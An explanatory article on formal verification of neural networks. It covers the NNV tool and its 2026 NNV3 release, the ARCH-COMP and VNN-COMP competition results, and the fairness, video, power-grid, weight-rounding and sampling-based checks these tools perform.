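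Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was a better way of dividing the space in which CORA approximates a nonlinear equation, so that each approximation has less error. The second was Koopman linearisation, which approximates a nonlinear system by a linear one, usually with more dimensions. That could make sense here, since extra dimensions add much less computation when the system is linear.

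### ARCH-COMP and the reach of current tools

The yearly ARCH-COMP comparison has included a category for neural network control systems since 2019. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019), by Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, covers the first round. Johnson was first author of the 2020 and 2021 reports, with Manzanas Lopez second. Manzanas Lopez was then first author of *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (2022), *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (2023), *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), each time with Matthias Althoff of the CORA team second.

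These joint reports describe the tools, define the test problems and present each team's results, but do not rank the tools. In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson also made up the team for NNV, one of five tools that year. NNV was not among the four tools in 2026, so the latest round does not show how it now compares with the others.

The cruise-control problem has become much easier. In the 2026 results, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each solved it in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds. A drone with 12 state variables was much harder. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone would reach its target height and stay there. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour, after splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved the property only after shrinking each starting range to a hundredth of its width.

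No tool solved the spacecraft-docking problem, although it has only four state variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew out of control, much like the range in the lane example. JuliaReach could prove the requirement for only half the range of starting speeds. The controllers in the 2026 competition were tiny by the standards of modern AI, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

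Training a controller differently can also make it easier to verify. In a robot navigation problem, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained the standard way, but just over two seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points.

Other researchers are trying to stop errors from accumulating. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the usual forward calculation with one that runs backwards from the unsafe states. The system is safe if no permitted starting state can lead to an unsafe one. But running the calculation backwards through a network is difficult, and precise methods tend to become slow as systems grow.

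Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, treat many rounds as one large calculation, which preserves the links between states at different times. Their tool, CLIPPER, splits the calculation into cases when its bounds are too loose. They tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, using models that move in time steps. Four of the 12 specifications were false. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight and CORA proved five, but neither proved the drone or docking problems in this form.

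One of the four false specifications concerns a single pendulum. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved it in 2026 under the competition's usual model, in which the pendulum moves continuously and the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The specification fails when the pendulum moves in time steps, as in the CLIPPER tests, and immrax also found a violation under the assumption that the controller reacts continuously.

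## New uses, competition results and limits

In September 2026, Tumlin and colleagues presented NNV3, which applies star sets to videos, power grids and networks whose weights may change. It also adds fairness proofs and a mode that relies on random samples instead of a proof. Most of these methods began as separate prototypes with their own papers, and NNV3 brings them into one program. Manzanas Lopez co-wrote the earlier papers on malware, fairness, video and power grids, though never as first author. He did not co-write the papers on changing weights.

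The tests in the NNV3 paper are deliberately small. Tumlin and colleagues call them feasibility demonstrations, and others can rerun the whole set within several hours. The tests show which kinds of problem NNV can now handle, but they give little evidence of how large a network it can verify.

### Malware and fairness

Some antivirus programs use a neural network to decide whether a file is malicious. An attacker can try to fool the network by altering the file without changing what it does, for example by appending bytes or editing a section that the computer never runs. The property to verify is that the network still labels a malicious file as malicious after any such change up to a stated size.

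Robinette led a 2024 case study on verifying malware classifiers, with Manzanas Lopez as second of five authors. It covers both feature and image datasets, since a classifier can take either a list of a file's features or an image made from the file. In both cases, NNV checks the network over a permitted range of input values. An attacker edits the program itself, and if an edit pushes a feature outside that range, the proof no longer applies. Tumlin and colleagues list malware among NNV's new uses but give no results for it.

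FairNNV, which Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and four co-authors published in 2024, checks whether decisions about people, such as loan approvals, meet two definitions of fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to stay the same when only a sensitive attribute, such as sex, changes. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar outcomes, so the other inputs may also change by up to a stated amount, ε.

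For the NNV3 paper, the team tested two networks on US census records, which researchers commonly use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The small network has 24 hidden neurons and the medium one has 50. The table gives the share of records for which NNV certified the decision as fair, with the average time per record. In the first row, only the sensitive attribute changes.

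| ε | Small network | Time (seconds) | Medium network | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.78 | 87% | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 | 86% | 2.64 |
| 0.02 | 84% | 1.06 | 84% | 5.76 |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.40 | 82% | 10.10 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 | 71% | 21.75 |
| 0.07 | 50% | 3.41 | 50% | 39.73 |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 | 27% | 98.70 |

The first row gives the clearest evidence about discrimination, but a proof adds least there. If the sensitive attribute has only two values, running the network once with each value shows whether the attribute changes the output. A proof becomes useful when the other inputs can vary too.

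The lowest scores are harder to interpret. Any network that sorts people into two groups has a boundary between them, and as ε grows, more records are close enough to cross it. A change in working hours, for instance, might be a good reason to predict a different income. A score of 22 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the network discriminates against the other 78 per cent.

A high score also does not rule out unequal treatment of groups. Occupation may correlate with sex, so a network can ignore sex and still give men and women very different results on average. Tumlin and colleagues did not compare FairNNV with other tools, such as FairSquare and Justicia, because those mainly check fairness between groups. The researchers plan to add group fairness later.

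### Videos, power grids and changing weights

In a star set for video, the centre and each direction are whole videos. Video classifiers often slide small filters across both space and time. This operation is linear, so NNV can compute the resulting set exactly, as it does for an ordinary linear layer. Sasaki led the 2025 paper on the method, and Manzanas Lopez was second of four authors.

The NNV3 test used ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits. It checked whether the network would keep its label when every pixel in every frame could change by up to one, two or three brightness levels out of 255. NNV proved this for seven of the ten videos at each of the three limits, in 36 to 38 seconds on average. It returned "unknown" for the other three because of over-approximation. With so few videos, the success rate on similar ones could plausibly be from about 35 to 93 per cent.

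Longer videos quickly become a problem because, if every pixel can vary independently, the star needs one direction for each number in the video. A ten-second colour clip with 30 frames a second and 224 by 224 pixels contains about 45 million numbers. Stored in full, its star would have about 45 million directions, each as large as the clip itself.

In 2023, Manzanas Lopez, Pal and Johnson extended the star method to time series of varying length, so that one analysis can cover every length within stated limits.

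The method for power grids is called GraphStar. Engineers increasingly use graph neural networks in place of slower numerical programs to estimate the voltages in a grid. Each node of the graph represents a place where power lines meet, and each link represents a line. In every layer, a node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. This step is linear in the networks that GraphStar supports, so a star can represent the result exactly, including how two neighbours depend on the same uncertain power demand. GraphStar also allows uncertainty in the numbers attached to the lines. Tumlin was first author of the 2026 paper, and Manzanas Lopez was fourth of six.

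Tumlin and colleagues tested three network designs on a standard grid with 24 nodes, using ten cases for each design. They let the power at each node vary by amounts from 0.00001 to 0.01 in the network's units and checked whether the predicted voltages stayed within safe limits. They chart the share of nodes for which NNV proved this, but group violations and unknown results together. Even proofs for every node would cover only the predicted voltages, which could differ from the real ones.

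Zubair, Johnson and two co-authors developed ModelStar, the method for verifying networks whose weights may change. Weights can change through faulty hardware or through rounding, since companies often store them with fewer digits to save memory. A weight stored in 8 bits can take only 256 values, so rounding can move it by about 0.2 per cent of the full range. With changes of that size, NNV proved 69 of 100 images safe in the digit-reading test.

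Suppose a neuron multiplies its input x by a weight w that may shift by δ. The result is

(w + δ)x = wx + δx.

If x is fixed at 3, the product (w + δ)x equals 3w + 3δ, which a star can represent exactly because it is linear in δ. If x can also vary, so that x = 3 + α, the result contains the product δα. A star allows only linear expressions, so NNV has to over-approximate. The same difficulty arises when weights change in several layers, because the input to the second changed layer is already uncertain. Each additional uncertain weight also makes the star larger, and the linear programs in later layers take longer to solve.

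### Sampling instead of proving

For networks that are too large for star sets, NNV3 offers a method based on conformal inference, a statistical technique that uses a sample of past errors to put a limit on future ones. Hashemi and colleagues developed the method in 2025 for networks that label every pixel of an image. In medicine, NNV3 is used to analyze such networks on lung X-rays. Manzanas Lopez is third of seven authors on one of the group's two papers, but he is not an author of the other, which is the main basis for the method in NNV3.

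NNV first runs random inputs through the network to look for a violation. If it finds none, it trains a simpler model to imitate the network. It then draws a fresh set of inputs, the calibration set, and measures how far the simpler model's output is from the network's on each one. It uses these errors to choose a bound and enlarges the simpler model's reachable set by that amount. If the enlarged set doesn't overlap the unsafe region, NNV reports that the specification holds.

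In the NNV3 test, a new input from the same sampling distribution as the calibration set has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of producing an output inside the enlarged set. This guarantee holds with at least 99.9 per cent confidence over the choice of calibration set.

A simplified version of the calculation shows where these numbers come from. Let q be the error that only 0.1 per cent of inputs exceed, and let the bound be the largest error in the calibration set. The bound is too low only if every calibration input has an error below q. For m inputs, the chance of this is 0.999^m, which falls below 0.1 per cent at m = 6,905. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 inputs, exactly the number needed to give the same guarantee with the second-largest error as the bound.

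A proof about all inputs is much stronger than this guarantee, which allows up to one input in a thousand to produce an output outside the set. Some of those outputs may be unsafe. If a camera delivers 30 frames a second and the frames follow the sampling distribution, up to about one frame every 33 seconds, on average, could produce an output outside the set. Real frames may follow a different distribution, in which case the 99.9 per cent figure doesn't apply. Attacks are a bigger problem, because attackers search for the exceptions instead of drawing inputs at random. There is also a chance of up to 0.1 per cent that the calibration set was misleading.

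The team tried the sampling method on TinyYOLO, a small network that finds objects in pictures. It randomly chose three of the 72 problems in a VNN-COMP test set, and NNV reported that all three specifications held, taking 111 to 132 seconds for each. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) list results for the same 72 problems in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. α,β-CROWN proved most of the specifications outright, without sampling, usually in about ten seconds.

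### NNV at VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP is the best available comparison between NNV and competing tools, because the organisers run all the tools themselves on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and none if it fails to decide a problem within the time limit. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

The organisers group the problems into test sets and give the best tool in each set a score of 100. The other tools receive scores in proportion to their points. A tool's final score is the sum of its scores over all sets. In 2024, for example, α,β-CROWN solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems and NNV solved 97, so NNV scored 52.2 on that set.

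Manzanas Lopez was on the NNV team in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but not in 2026. In 2021, the team was Pal and Johnson (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*). The table covers the main track of four competitions, and α,β-CROWN won all of them.

| Year | NNV's place | NNV's score | Winner's score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
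| 2023 | 6th of 7 | 176.4 | 930.9 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 5th of 8 | 530.0 | 1,200.0 | 1,200 |
| 2025 | 5th of 7 | 796.4 | 1,566.9 | 1,600 |
| 2026 | 5th of 13 | 1,149.5 | 2,344.0 | 2,400 |

NNV's share of the possible score rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 44 per cent in 2024, and has stayed close to half since then. In 2023, the team used the same procedure for every problem and entered only six of the ten test sets. From 2024 on, it adapted the procedure to each test set. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* records 35 penalties for NNV. That count combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so it doesn't show whether NNV ever reported a false specification as proved.

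NNV's fifth place in 2024 may overstate its performance. Two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, lost points that year for correct answers in the wrong format, and NeuralSAT scored zero. In 2025, NNV's result depended on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. The same network can give slightly different outputs on different computers, so an input that breaks a specification on one may narrowly satisfy it on another. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong when a tolerance of one millionth was allowed, and it fell to sixth place with a score of 697.3.

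NNV's procedure helps explain why it trails the leading tools. It tries a limited number of random inputs, then a relaxed star method, then a more precise one, and finally the exact method if time allows. These steps all run on CPUs. The leading tools split a problem into many smaller ones and bound them in parallel on a GPU. NNV uses a GPU only for its sampling mode. An answer from that mode can earn the same ten points as a proof if no other tool produces a counterexample.

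*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that NNV solved 1,991 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that its developer entered as a baseline, found 1,007 violations to NNV's 963, but it proved 544 specifications, compared with 1,028 for NNV.

The Vanderbilt team also entered n2v, a new version of NNV written in Python. It came eighth with a score of 984.5. It found 1,045 violations, more than NNV, but proved only 632 specifications. It doesn't require a MATLAB licence and works directly with PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build networks. n2v had the same competition team as NNV, which didn't include Manzanas Lopez.

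Second place went to vibecheck, with 2,278.6 points and no wrong answers. It solved 3,108 problems, over a thousand more than NNV, and combines several methods, including star sets. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Bak has worked on star sets for years and also helped to develop nnenum, which came eleventh. The result suggests that experts can now produce a competitive verifier far more quickly than before, but it doesn't show what someone without Bak's experience could build.

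### Breadth and its limits

Tumlin and colleagues accept that specialised tools may beat NNV on particular problems, but argue that NNV handles a wider range of networks, data and requirements than any other tool. They compare 16 tools in ten categories, from ordinary networks to control systems, and NNV is the only one that covers all ten. They credit no other tool with even partial support for 3D data, changing weights or time series of varying length.

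This defence is fair for an engineer who has to check several kinds of system, or one that no other tool accepts. VNN-COMP leaves out much of what NNV can do, including neural ODEs and fairness. But NNV's developers chose the ten categories, and none covers transformers, the design behind modern language models. NNV3 does not support them, although α,β-CROWN does.

The obstacle is attention, an operation that computes how much each part of a transformer's input should influence the others. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so it produces the same kind of product as δα in the weight example. It also involves exponentials, which a star can't represent exactly either. NNV3 doesn't support autoregressive networks, which generate an output piece by piece and use each piece as input for the next. Most language models are autoregressive and use attention.

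Other tools have also had limited success with transformers. VNN-COMP has a test set with two image-recognition transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers. No tool solved even half of the set's 200 problems in 2024, according to Brix and colleagues' results. Another VNN-COMP test set covers text, including questions to medical chatbots. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small network that classifies the list.

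Tumlin and colleagues note that ModelStar covers rounding errors in stored weights, but not the rounding that occurs when a chip also calculates with fewer digits. The team plans to add this, along with support for graphs that change over time. Work on star sets for transformers has already begun.
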